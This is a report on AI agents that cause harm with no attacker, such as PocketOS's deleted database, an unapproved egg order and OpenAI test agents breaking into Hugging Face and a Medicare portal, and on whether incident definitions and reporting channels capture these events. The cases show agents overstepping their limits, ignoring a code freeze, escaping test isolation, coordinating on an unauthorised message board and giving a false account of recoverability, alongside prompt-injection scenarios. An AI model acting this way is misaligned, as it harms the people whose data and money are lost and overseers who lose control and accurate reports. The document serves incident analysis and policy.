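# Harmful AI Agent Actions Without an Attacker: Do Incident Definitions and Reporting Channels Record Them?

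## What is a harmful agent action without an attacker, and which rules might apply to it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a command line, a web browser or a payment account. A chatbot's user decides what to do with its answer, but an agent can delete a file, submit a form or pay a bill itself. A no-attacker incident is an event in which an agent's own action causes harm although nobody attacked, hijacked or maliciously instructed it. An attacker is a person or group, inside or outside the organisation, who deliberately causes or steers the harm. Without any attacker, agents have deleted live databases, bought things nobody approved and entered other organisations' systems. Most incident-reporting rules were developed for other kinds of event, chiefly break-ins, and it is unclear whether they cover no-attacker incidents.

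### How an agent acts, and in whose name

An agent system consists of at least one generative AI model and some "scaffolding", according to the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Scaffolding is ordinary software that connects the model to its tools. It gives the model the user's instruction and a description of the tools, and the model replies with an action, such as a database command. The scaffolding runs the command and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next action. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished. The user may watch every step or see only the final result.

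Most of these tools need a credential, which is a password, key or token that a computer system accepts as proof of permission, and someone has to give the agent one. NIST's *Back to the Future* describes the common ways of doing so. People give the agent their own passwords or a long-lived key to an outside service, or they run it inside their own user account, where it can do whatever they can do. A long-lived key shows only that the caller holds it, so the affected system's log will often record the agent's action under the person's name. Identifying agents is even harder for public websites, which may be unable to tell an agent from the customer whose login it uses.

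Better arrangements include a separate identity for each agent and short-lived tokens that cover one narrow job. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to let systems distinguish agents from people and link each agent's actions to the person who authorised them. The project would at first cover only agents inside an organisation and leave agents from outside for later.

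In this report, the developer is whoever built the model or agent, the operator is whoever ran it, and the affected party is whoever suffered the harm. The same party can have more than one of these roles. For example, a firm whose agent deletes the firm's data is both operator and affected party.

### Four explanations for one missing table

In an invented example, a company that sells concert tickets keeps its orders in a database table. Before a software release, an engineer asks a coding agent to delete the test orders, and the agent works with the engineer's database password. The table of real orders then disappears. The only relevant line in the database log records that the engineer's account sent a command to delete the table.

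An outside attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent delete the orders. The attacker hides the instruction in material the agent reads in the course of its work, such as a support ticket sent to the company.

A malicious user could equally be behind the deletion. A colleague with a grudge, who isn't allowed to touch the database himself, could hide the deletion in a routine request to the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other national cyber agencies, describes a similar scenario in which an insider tells a patching agent to install a security update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

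Or the engineer mistakenly typed the name of the live table instead of the test table, and the agent did what he typed.

The choice may also have been the agent's own. In that case, the request was clear and covered only test orders, but the agent ran into an error, deleted the whole table to rebuild it, and never checked which database it was working on.

It can be hard to tell a person's mistake from an agent's choice. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, gave NIST the example of a user who tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person. The user means the messages that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every message that meets either. Anthropic describes this as something the user never intended to authorise, though the agent's reading fits the literal wording. A workable rule is to ask who picked the harmful act.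 It is the person's mistake if they named the thing to delete, and the agent's choice if the agent picked the target or the method, even if somebody had carelessly given it a password for the live system.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a study that rebuilds reported incidents offline, uses a similar rule to label causes. When a report names several causes, the study uses the one closest to the agent's decision. Earlier carelessness still matters for prevention. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats an incident as the end of a chain that runs from the agent's design, through the task and tools it received, to an error in how it understood or decided something.

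The log line at the ticket company fits all four explanations. To choose between them, an investigator needs the prompts, the material the agent read during the task, the tools it could use and, if the developer keeps it, the model's written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases usually lack the sensitive parts of this record. Even full logs may not show which explanation is right, because an agent can act differently on what looks like the same prompt, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn. In-Q-Tel (2026), a technology investor that serves the US intelligence agencies, says it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong. The press can also assign blame too soon. Wang and colleagues found a headline that blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and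 blamed human error.

The ticket company knows within minutes that its orders are gone, but it may not know why for weeks. If a reporting rule depends on the cause, the company may therefore still not know whether the rule applies when the deadline arrives.

The categories officials have proposed do not match the four explanations. Raunak and Cihon (2026) suggested two categories in *AI Incident Management*, slides for a NIST workshop. One covers attacks that compromise an AI system, and the other covers harm from the misuse or malfunction of one. The hidden instruction in the support ticket belongs with the attacks. The colleague's grudge and the agent's own choice would both go under misuse or malfunction, although the company would respond to the grudge by disciplining an employee and to the agent's choice by changing the agent or its access.

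### What a deletion damages

Security rules usually describe damage to three properties of data and systems: confidentiality (data stay secret from those with no right to see them), integrity (data stay correct and complete) and availability (people who need the data or the system can use them). Deleting the orders table damages integrity, because the records no longer show what customers bought, and availability, because staff cannot look up an order. This is true whoever caused the deletion. Confidentiality is lost only if somebody also read or copied the table. A backup shortens the outage and may reduce the permanent loss to the orders placed since the last copy.

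NIST accepts that an AI agent can cause harm without an attack. Its request for information names three risks of putting a model inside an agent: attacks on the model, backdoors planted in it, and the behaviour of uncompromised models that may still threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity. Its examples of the third are models that meet the literal wording of a goal but miss its purpose, or that pursue the wrong goal. Princeton's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a reply to the request, widens this third category by arguing that an agent can pose a threat without having a wrong goal, because the same agent, given the same task under identical conditions, frequently produces different outcomes.

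Anthropic argued in its own reply that the three properties fit badly because the harms are often actions in the world, not changes in data. This is true of some of its examples. An agent with no access to the personnel system could work out salaries from budgets, offer letters and public information that it had permission to read, without anyone opening a secret file they had no right to open. An unwanted purchase leaves the shop's records accurate and the bank's computers running, but the buyer loses money. The argument does not hold for the emails, because deleting messages that the user wanted to keep is as clear a loss of integrity and availability as the ticket company's.

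### Three bodies of rules

Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told a 2026 conference that companies share no definition of an AI incident and added, "There may be no attacker here", according to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*. Three bodies of rules might still apply to a harmful agent action without an attacker, and each requires a different party to report it.

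Security rules protect systems and the data in them. They mostly require the organisation that runs the affected system, such as a bank, hospital, electricity company or government department, to report the incident to a national cyber agency or its sector's regulator, often within hours or days. If personal data are involved, the organisation may also have to notify a data protection authority and the people concerned. Some European rules also apply to makers of software and connected devices. The sector rules don't cover many ordinary businesses, so the ticket company might not have to report to anyone even if a criminal had deleted its orders. The agent's developer generally has to report only if it also runs the affected system or makes a product that the rules cover.

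AI safety rules aim to protect people from grave outcomes such as death, serious injury or the loss of control over a powerful model. They usually place the main duty on the developer, though an operator may have to pass on what it knows. Reports go to an authority that supervises AI or, in California, to the state's emergency services office. Some of the duties have yet to take effect. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance issued in October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), asks organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents to notify the government of incidents and to coordinate with affected parties. It may also apply to firms that only deploy such agents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the new official term for AI, which an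 executive order told federal agencies to adopt, as ExecutiveGov reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The guidance recommends preparing channels for incoming reports, but it is written for organisations that train, evaluate or run agents, and Parnes (2026) complains in the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that it leaves victims exposed.

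Product and payment law compensates buyers and users, and the report usually comes from the person who lost out. A customer reports a payment she did not approve to her bank or card issuer, which must investigate and may have to refund her. Someone harmed by a defective product brings a claim against the manufacturer. Manufacturers must warn product safety regulators about dangerous goods, but those duties centre on physical injury. A refund can therefore settle the matter without any public body learning that an agent made the purchase.

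### Four tests for a definition

Whether a body of rules can record a no-attacker incident depends largely on how it defines the event. Four questions bring out the differences.

1. Does the definition ask about effect? An effect-based definition counts an event because of what it did, whatever caused it. It matters which effects are on the list: lost data, injury and lost money lead to different laws.

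2. Does it ask about cause or actor? Some definitions need an attacker. The October guidance does the reverse with its "SI control incident", a significant action that breaks the limits an operator has set and that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. An agent that obeys a prompt injection counts as instructed, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, so the event falls outside the definition.

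3. Does it ask about permission, and whose? An account may have the power to do something that the task did not call for. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of a purchasing agent that may compare offers but may not place an order. Legal authority is a further matter, and a court could find that the owner of an account gave it to the agent along with the password. Harm can also come from inside the task. In the experiments of *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), agents that each handled an incident of their own sometimes overstated its severity to get ahead of another agent. Two defences blocked agents from touching each other's incidents, yet neither could refuse the overstatement, because every agent had the right to rate its own incident. In one run the other agent missed its deadline as a result.

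4. Does it set a threshold of severity? Rules may count deaths, users affected, money lost or hours of outage, or use a word such as "significant". A near miss, an event that could have caused harm and did not, falls below most thresholds unless the rules provide for it separately, as the October guidance does.

Two definitions treat the ticket company's missing table very differently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident, in the wording that Ezell and colleagues quote, as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of several listed harms. This definition requires no attacker and applies whether or not the agent had permission, so all four explanations for the missing table could qualify. It is unclear whether the loss counts as a listed harm, because the closest one is harm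 to property and a table of orders may not be property. Under the October guidance, only one of the four explanations, the agent's own choice, could be a control incident. The company would have to show that the request covered only test orders, that nobody had steered the agent towards the live table, and that the loss was significant.

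## What have agents done when nobody was attacking them?

In the best-known events of this kind, somebody lost data, money or control over who may enter a system. Later sections apply the rules to one event of each kind. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company. In February 2025 a browsing agent bought a newspaper columnist a dozen eggs that he hadn't ordered. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. PocketOS and the columnist had chosen to use an agent, but the Australian government had not, and it learned of the access twelve weeks later in an email from OpenAI.

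### SaaStr and Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who sell business software, was building an application with Replit's agent, which writes programs from plain-language descriptions. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and Wang and colleagues recount that he had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent then ran commands that wiped the live production database. Lemkin wrote in public posts that it had held records on some 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

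Nobody attacked the agent. Wang and colleagues write that it had a standing rule against changes, but its task seemed to require changing the database, and its credentials worked on the live data. The reported cause was that the agent's development work and the live site shared one database, so a command that would have been harmless on a test copy destroyed real records.

The agent also gave a false account afterwards. According to Lemkin, it wrote that the data could not be recovered, but he then recovered them with Replit's rollback function. Lemkin described the incident publicly on X, where Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and promised to keep development and live databases separate. In October, Replit (2025) announced, without mentioning SaaStr, that it would keep deleted databases for seven days, during which its support staff could restore them on request.

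Wang and colleagues report an even broader deletion at DataTalks.Club, an online community for people learning data work. They say Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the site's whole live setup by running a command that removes everything a configuration file manages.

### PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to run their reservations, payments and fleets. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Crane, gave the fullest account of the deletion of its production data in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day, while he still believed that three months of data were gone.

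On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, the agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which the cloud host Railway keeps a customer's database. It needed a token to do that and found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web addresses for its services, and Crane did not know that it could also delete storage.

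The agent sent Railway a single request to delete a volume, which turned out to be the live one. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway had no confirmation step for requests that came from a program. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gave Railway's account and confirmed the sequence of events. Railway's systems had accepted a valid token and carried out the request, as they would for any script. He agreed that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, and that it had treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. The customer and the host each had reason to blame the other, so their agreement on this point is good evidence.

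Crane and Abdelwahab disagreed about the token and the backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full permissions and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, some limited to one environment of one project, but that this token covered the whole account. He conceded that Railway's setup pages did not make clear which kind to choose and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. Crane also wrote that Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data, so the same request had wiped them. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate copies at another site for disaster recovery.

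That Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers had no account in the restored database, although the payment company was still billing them.

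On 27 April, three days after the deletion, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data had been recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduced the message. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was running again "with all their data". PocketOS therefore suffered an outage and a temporary loss of records, and bookings had to be rebuilt by hand. A rule that counts hours of interruption would include the outage, while a rule that counts only permanent loss would not.

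Other customers could not count on such a rescue. In the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that deletions requested through the programming interface were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. Railway has since extended the window to the programming interface. One agent's mistake may have been reported only on the forum. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo wrote that he had asked the integrated agent to analyse a connection error, and that it had deleted the database, set up a new one and left him with an empty disk. The disk had held about 400 megabytes of backups of a live database. Nobody replied in the thread, but its status was changed to "solved". According to Abdelwahab's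 post, the agent in Railway's dashboard asks the user to review every destructive step. If this was the agent the customer used, he may have approved the deletion, but he does not say whether he did.

Within ten minutes, Crane had publicly notified Railway's chief executive and head of solutions on X. More than thirty hours later, he was still waiting to hear whether the data could be recovered. He worked with his customers, contacted lawyers and invited reporters to write to him. His account mentions no report to a cyber agency, a data protection authority or the police, although the missing records included rental customers' profiles. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data were restored. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that accepts reports from anyone, lists the deletion as incident 1469.

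Much of the press coverage dwelt on what Crane called the agent's confession. When he asked why it had deleted the data, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether other environments used the same volume, and had broken its rules. A language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a new passage that fits the conversation, and that passage may not describe what produced the action. The Replit agent's explanation, for example, was partly false. The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted is also narrower than the headline suggests. It forbade destructive commands in git, a version-tracking tool, unless the user asked for them, but the agent applied it to a storage deletion. Crane wrote that the wording matched Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules.

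Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. He listed earlier complaints about Cursor, including a December 2025 case in which a user told the agent not to run anything, the agent ran more commands, and a Cursor employee then acknowledged a critical bug. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, a company that sells password and access management, called the deletion an access control failure in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*. The agent still chose the deletion, and a token with too many permissions let it succeed.

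PocketOS operated the agent and was affected by the deletion, as were the rental firms that were its customers and the people at the counters. Cursor built the agent, Anthropic built the model, and Railway ran the system where the deletion took place.

### Eggs and a wallet

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, was testing Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. He asked it to find the cheapest eggs he could have delivered. Operator placed an order through the grocery service Instacart, where Fowler had a payment card on file. The dozen eggs cost him $31.43 with delivery and fees. OpenAI had advertised that Operator would ask for confirmation before buying anything. After Fowler contacted the company, it acknowledged that the safeguard had failed and promised to improve it.

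The sum was small, but the purchase is a clear example of harm without an attacker. Fowler had asked for a price comparison, so the purchase was the agent's choice and not the result of a careless instruction. Nobody broke into anything. Fowler had given Operator the use of his account, the shop received an ordinary order, and the card payment went through correctly. No data were lost or exposed, and the only harm was financial. Fowler was both the operator and the affected party, and OpenAI was the developer. Unlike most buyers, he could also write about the purchase in a newspaper column.

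A transfer in February 2026 involved far more money, at least on paper. An agent called Lobstar Wilde traded cryptocurrency from a wallet its creator had given it and talked to people on social media. When a stranger there asked it for a small sum, it sent him tokens with a market value of about 441,000 dollars. The press attributed the amount to a mistake by the agent. The market value is the number of tokens multiplied by their price at the time, and selling a large holding of a thinly traded token all at once seldom brings in that much.

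This case is closer to the boundary than the eggs because somebody did ask for money. But the stranger asked for a small gift, and by the accounts given at the time he neither requested nor expected the amount that arrived. The agent was therefore responsible for the size of the transfer, which made it harmful. If the stranger had written the message to trick the agent into sending everything, the transfer would have been an attack.

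### Break-ins that began as tests

Agents have also entered systems that belonged to neither their developer nor their user. In the largest case, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when, between 11 and 13 July 2026, they broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

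Science Media Centre's *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself* noted in July that OpenAI had called the attack an "unprecedented incident". In August METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the test would score them, rather than stealing the answers.

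Whether this incident had an attacker depends on whose view one takes. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking exercise, but nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a target, so no person deliberately directed the harm. Hugging Face's staff had only their own logs to go by, so to them it would have looked like any other intrusion.

Other tests have also reached real systems by mistake. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test run by Irregular, an outside security firm. Irregular had meant to keep the exercise off the internet, but a configuration error left it connected. The made-up name of the practice target happened to match a real web address, and the model exploited the real site, believing, according to OpenAI, that it was part of the exercise. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during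 tests with faulty configurations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

Fortune (2026) reported in September on a separate episode in which OpenAI agents ran their own message board on a German wiki. OpenAI discussed it publicly only after Reuters had reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company then conceded that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, its word for behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. Fortune added that OpenAI was writing its own reporting framework, and that some safety researchers thought a voluntary framework would not be enough.

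### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched the records of its past tests and training runs for similar behaviour and found the Medicare case.

The agent was internal to OpenAI, lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and had been given a research question about public spending on medicine. It worked in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up aggregate figures. Services Australia, the agency that pays out Medicare and other benefits, runs the site. The site denied the agent access to certain information. In Information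 Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared what the agent did next to scaling a fence.

OpenAI later said the agent had read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back, all without an account or a password. A company spokesperson said the information included aggregate health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way back in. Services Australia checked the server's logs against this description, and its briefing to the minister on 18 September also reported no evidence of access to personal data. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the government has since published the information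 taken from the portal.

The agent compromised confidentiality by reading files that were not public, though none concerned individual patients. The test file was a small unauthorised change to the server. Services Australia itself took the portal offline as a precaution, almost three months after the agent's visit.

On 23 November the government presented nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament. Information Age used them to reconstruct who knew what and when. The last row of the table comes from the government's public announcement.

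| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | The agent enters the Medicare statistics portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the event internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, tell the Australian Signals Directorate at 5.26 pm and take the portal offline at 6 pm |
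| 17 September | The agency's security chief briefs the advisers of its minister, Katy Gallagher |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of it |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it at a press conference in New York |

OpenAI waited at least 29 days after documenting the event before telling anyone in Australia. It then wrote to an inbox meant for public tips about security weaknesses and called the matter a "security vulnerability". Staff checked that inbox once a day. They handled the message like any other tip, first confirming that the weakness existed and then closing it, and rated the incident "low" in impact. According to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news report carried on HeadTopics, Marles met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,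 about a week before the formal notice arrived.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned that it was better to notify people with partial information. Asked why OpenAI had not gone to ministers, he said his colleagues had seen a technical problem and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He also accepted a suggestion that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. In that case, the agency could not have reported the breach, even if it had a duty to.

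The delay in Australia had a different cause. Services Australia handled the event as a cybersecurity matter, and nobody there thought of the country's AI Safety Institute until a member of the minister's staff asked about it on 19 September. The agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, replied that his team had concentrated on verifying and containing the problem and would be happy to contact the institute the following week. The staff member suggested doing so on the Monday, because people would ask when the institute had been told. Officials also told the minister in their briefing that the breach had no regulatory implications. McDonald planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without the agency's consent.

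It is less clear how many government sites the agents touched. Albanese first named three besides the Medicare portal: the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. Marles called the activity on those three entirely normal because it had involved only public information. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, and that some of the data were not public. According to the documents tabled in November, an agent had also tried and failed to get non-public data from the health institute. That attempt was a near miss, even if the agent's reading of other pages there was normal.

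The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that OpenAI's search goes back to November 2025. By early October the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents with its agents, and it was spending over 500,000 US dollars a day reviewing records. It had also begun to monitor models in training as they ran. Kwon told the committee that this had let OpenAI alert New South Wales to another break-in within 48 hours. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website.

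Besides the parliamentary inquiry, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet carried out a rapid review of how the government had handled the incident. Albanese released its 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all, but the government has not published the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The reviewers recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents that agents cause. They also recommended that it explore protections for companies that report early, including for near misses. Without the findings, the public has no official account of why the agent got in or why the notice took so long.

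Until a new law exists, developers can choose whether to report incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to parliament and said they would welcome a duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The Australian government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027. It is unclear whether the June breach broke any Australian law. The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to the report on HeadTopics.

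The AI Incident Database nevertheless lists the event as incident 1707. The Australian Signals Directorate's annual threat report in October also warned of new threats from "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing", according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. In this case, OpenAI was both developer and operator, and Services Australia was the affected party.

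### Cases where the blame is in dispute

In all three test events, the company that built the agent, ran it, or owned the system it acted on accepted that the agent had taken the action, but companies don't always accept this.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI tool had caused an interruption at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, the previous December. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system, and that Kiro had chosen to delete the environment and rebuild it. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon publicly attributed it to user error, not AI. It said that an engineer had broader permissions than he should have, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It added that the interruption affected only one service, which shows customers their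 costs, in a single region of mainland China.

Amazon's reply and the newspaper's story address different questions. The permissions explain why the change could go through, but not who decided on deletion. If the sources were right that Kiro picked the method, the interruption resembles the PocketOS deletion, in which someone had also left too much access available. If an engineer told Kiro to rebuild the environment, Amazon's description is the better one. Amazon sells Kiro and had a reason to defend it, while the newspaper relied on anonymous sources. Amazon has the logs that could settle the matter but has not published them.

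According to ITPro, an engineer at Meta followed an agent's advice, which exposed user data to employees who were not authorized to see it. ITPro attributed the incident to human error. Because a person carried out the agent's bad advice, the incident does not count as an agent's action under this report's working definition, although someone counting harm from AI systems in general would probably include it.

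It remains unclear whether an AI agent deleted a season of the Swedish edition of the competition series *The Challenge* a few weeks before broadcast. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* relayed a report in the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources said an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it. The backup had failed too, and the producers had to cut the whole season again from the raw footage. TV4, the broadcaster that had commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor". Its programme director had earlier denied that an agent had acted on its own, while conceding that it wasn't clear what had happened.

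That early denial weakens TV4's position a little. "The human factor" could mean that an employee deleted the files, or that an employee gave an agent access to the server or a badly worded order and the agent deleted them. In the second case, Aftonbladet's sources and the broadcaster could both be right. TV4 has kept its investigation private, so nobody outside the company can check whether a person or an agent chose which files to delete.

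## How often does this happen, and what causes it?

Nobody knows how often AI agents cause harm without an attacker, because no public source counts both the harmful actions and the far larger number of ordinary ones. In the two collections of public reports with the clearest rules, 86% and 42% of the reported harm had no attacker. The figures differ partly because the collections include different events. The study with the higher figure also rebuilt many of the incidents and ran agents on them again, which gives the best evidence so far about causes.

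### Reported harm and demonstrated attacks

In November 2026 Wang and colleagues published ROGUE-AI, the replication study behind several of the cases in the previous section. They used AI agents to search the web and found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Other agents compared each incident with the most detailed source they could open, such as the company's or the victim's own account. These agents verified 244 incidents, 168 as recorded and 76 after correcting a detail, usually a number, a date or a model name. Of the other nine records, two contradicted their sources, including the record of the Swedish television deletion.

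The researchers kept 199 of the 244 incidents. They included an incident if an action the agent chose had caused the harm and if reproducing the incident would not require training a model. They excluded failures in a vendor's own infrastructure and cases where the agent's owner wanted the harm.

In 72 of the 199 cases, somebody suffered harm in real use. In 89, researchers demonstrated an attack on a product already on the market. Another 28 came from vendors' tests of their own models, and 10 came from threat reports about attack campaigns against agents.

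Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injection. Of the 89 demonstrations, 88 had an attacker and 76 were prompt injection. Pooling all 199 incidents would make untrusted instructions, the cause behind prompt injection, look like the leading problem, with 82 incidents.

The researchers' choice of subject probably explains much of this gap. A security researcher who finds a way to hijack a product can publish the method, but few people set out to show that an agent might empty the wrong folder. Security reports can have the same slant. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes the latest report on agents from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses. OWASP drew on vulnerability records, vendors' advisories and breach reports, and an agent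 that deletes a database on its own may produce none of these.

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) present 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, from court records to software advisories, and merged 115 duplicates. Each record needs a source they could open and a quotation that supports it. They separately recorded how each event became public and whether anyone suffered real harm.

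| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack seen in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Responsible disclosures, in which a researcher tells the vendor about a weakness so that it can be fixed, made up the largest group of records but involved almost no harm. Nearly every recorded safety failure caused harm, partly because failures that harm nobody seldom become news.

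The 92 safety failures are a broader group than the no-attacker incidents in this report. Only 38 of them involve a generative AI system that itself acted, and 34 of those caused real harm. Another 44 involve systems without generative AI, nearly all of them autonomous physical machines. Kumar and colleagues do not classify the remaining ten as actions by an agent.

Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* has 81 events with real harm if the count includes only generative systems that acted. Of these, 34 had no adversary and 44 were attacks or misuse in the wild, so the no-attacker share is 42%, compared with 86% in ROGUE-AI. According to the registry's website, "in the wild" covers misuse as well as attacks, so it includes people who use an agent as a weapon. ROGUE-AI excludes malicious owners and puts attack campaigns in a separate group. Adding its ten campaigns to its 72 harmful incidents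 would lower its no-attacker share to 76%. Differences in dates, searches or labels may explain the rest of the gap.

### What went wrong in the harmful cases

Wang and colleagues assigned one cause to each of the 72 incidents with real harm. Four causes account for 61 of them.

| Cause | What the agent did | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, folder, recipient, account or amount | 23 |
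| Unchecked authority | Took a high-impact step for which a human process would have required confirmation or a limit | 21 |
| Goal overreach | Pursued its goal outside its task, for example by escaping a test environment | 10 |
| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule from its user or owner, such as a code freeze | 7 |

The study gives causes for all 72 incidents together, including the ten with an attacker, so a few of the 61 may have involved an attacker. The DataTalks.Club deletion is a case of wrong target. The study's example of unchecked authority is coding agents that published internal screenshots in public repositories under employees' accounts. The hazard was often an ordinary part of the agent's surroundings. While working through a long inbox, one personal assistant shortened its record of the conversation and lost the user's instruction to suggest deletions but not make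 them. It then deleted more than 200 emails.

Data loss was the most common harm, occurring in 32 of the 72 incidents. Ten were containment breaches and another ten involved data disclosure, so a reporting rule that covers only leaked data would miss most of the incidents.

Two language models from different companies labelled the incidents from short summaries of the reports, and a third settled their disagreements. One of the researchers checked 30 incidents and agreed with the labels for cause and for whether there was an attacker in all 30. When a model labelled the 72 harmful incidents again, its labels matched the originals in 66 incidents on whether there was an attacker and in 55 on the cause. Even if all six mismatches about attackers were incidents wrongly labelled as having none, 56 of the 72 would still have no attacker.

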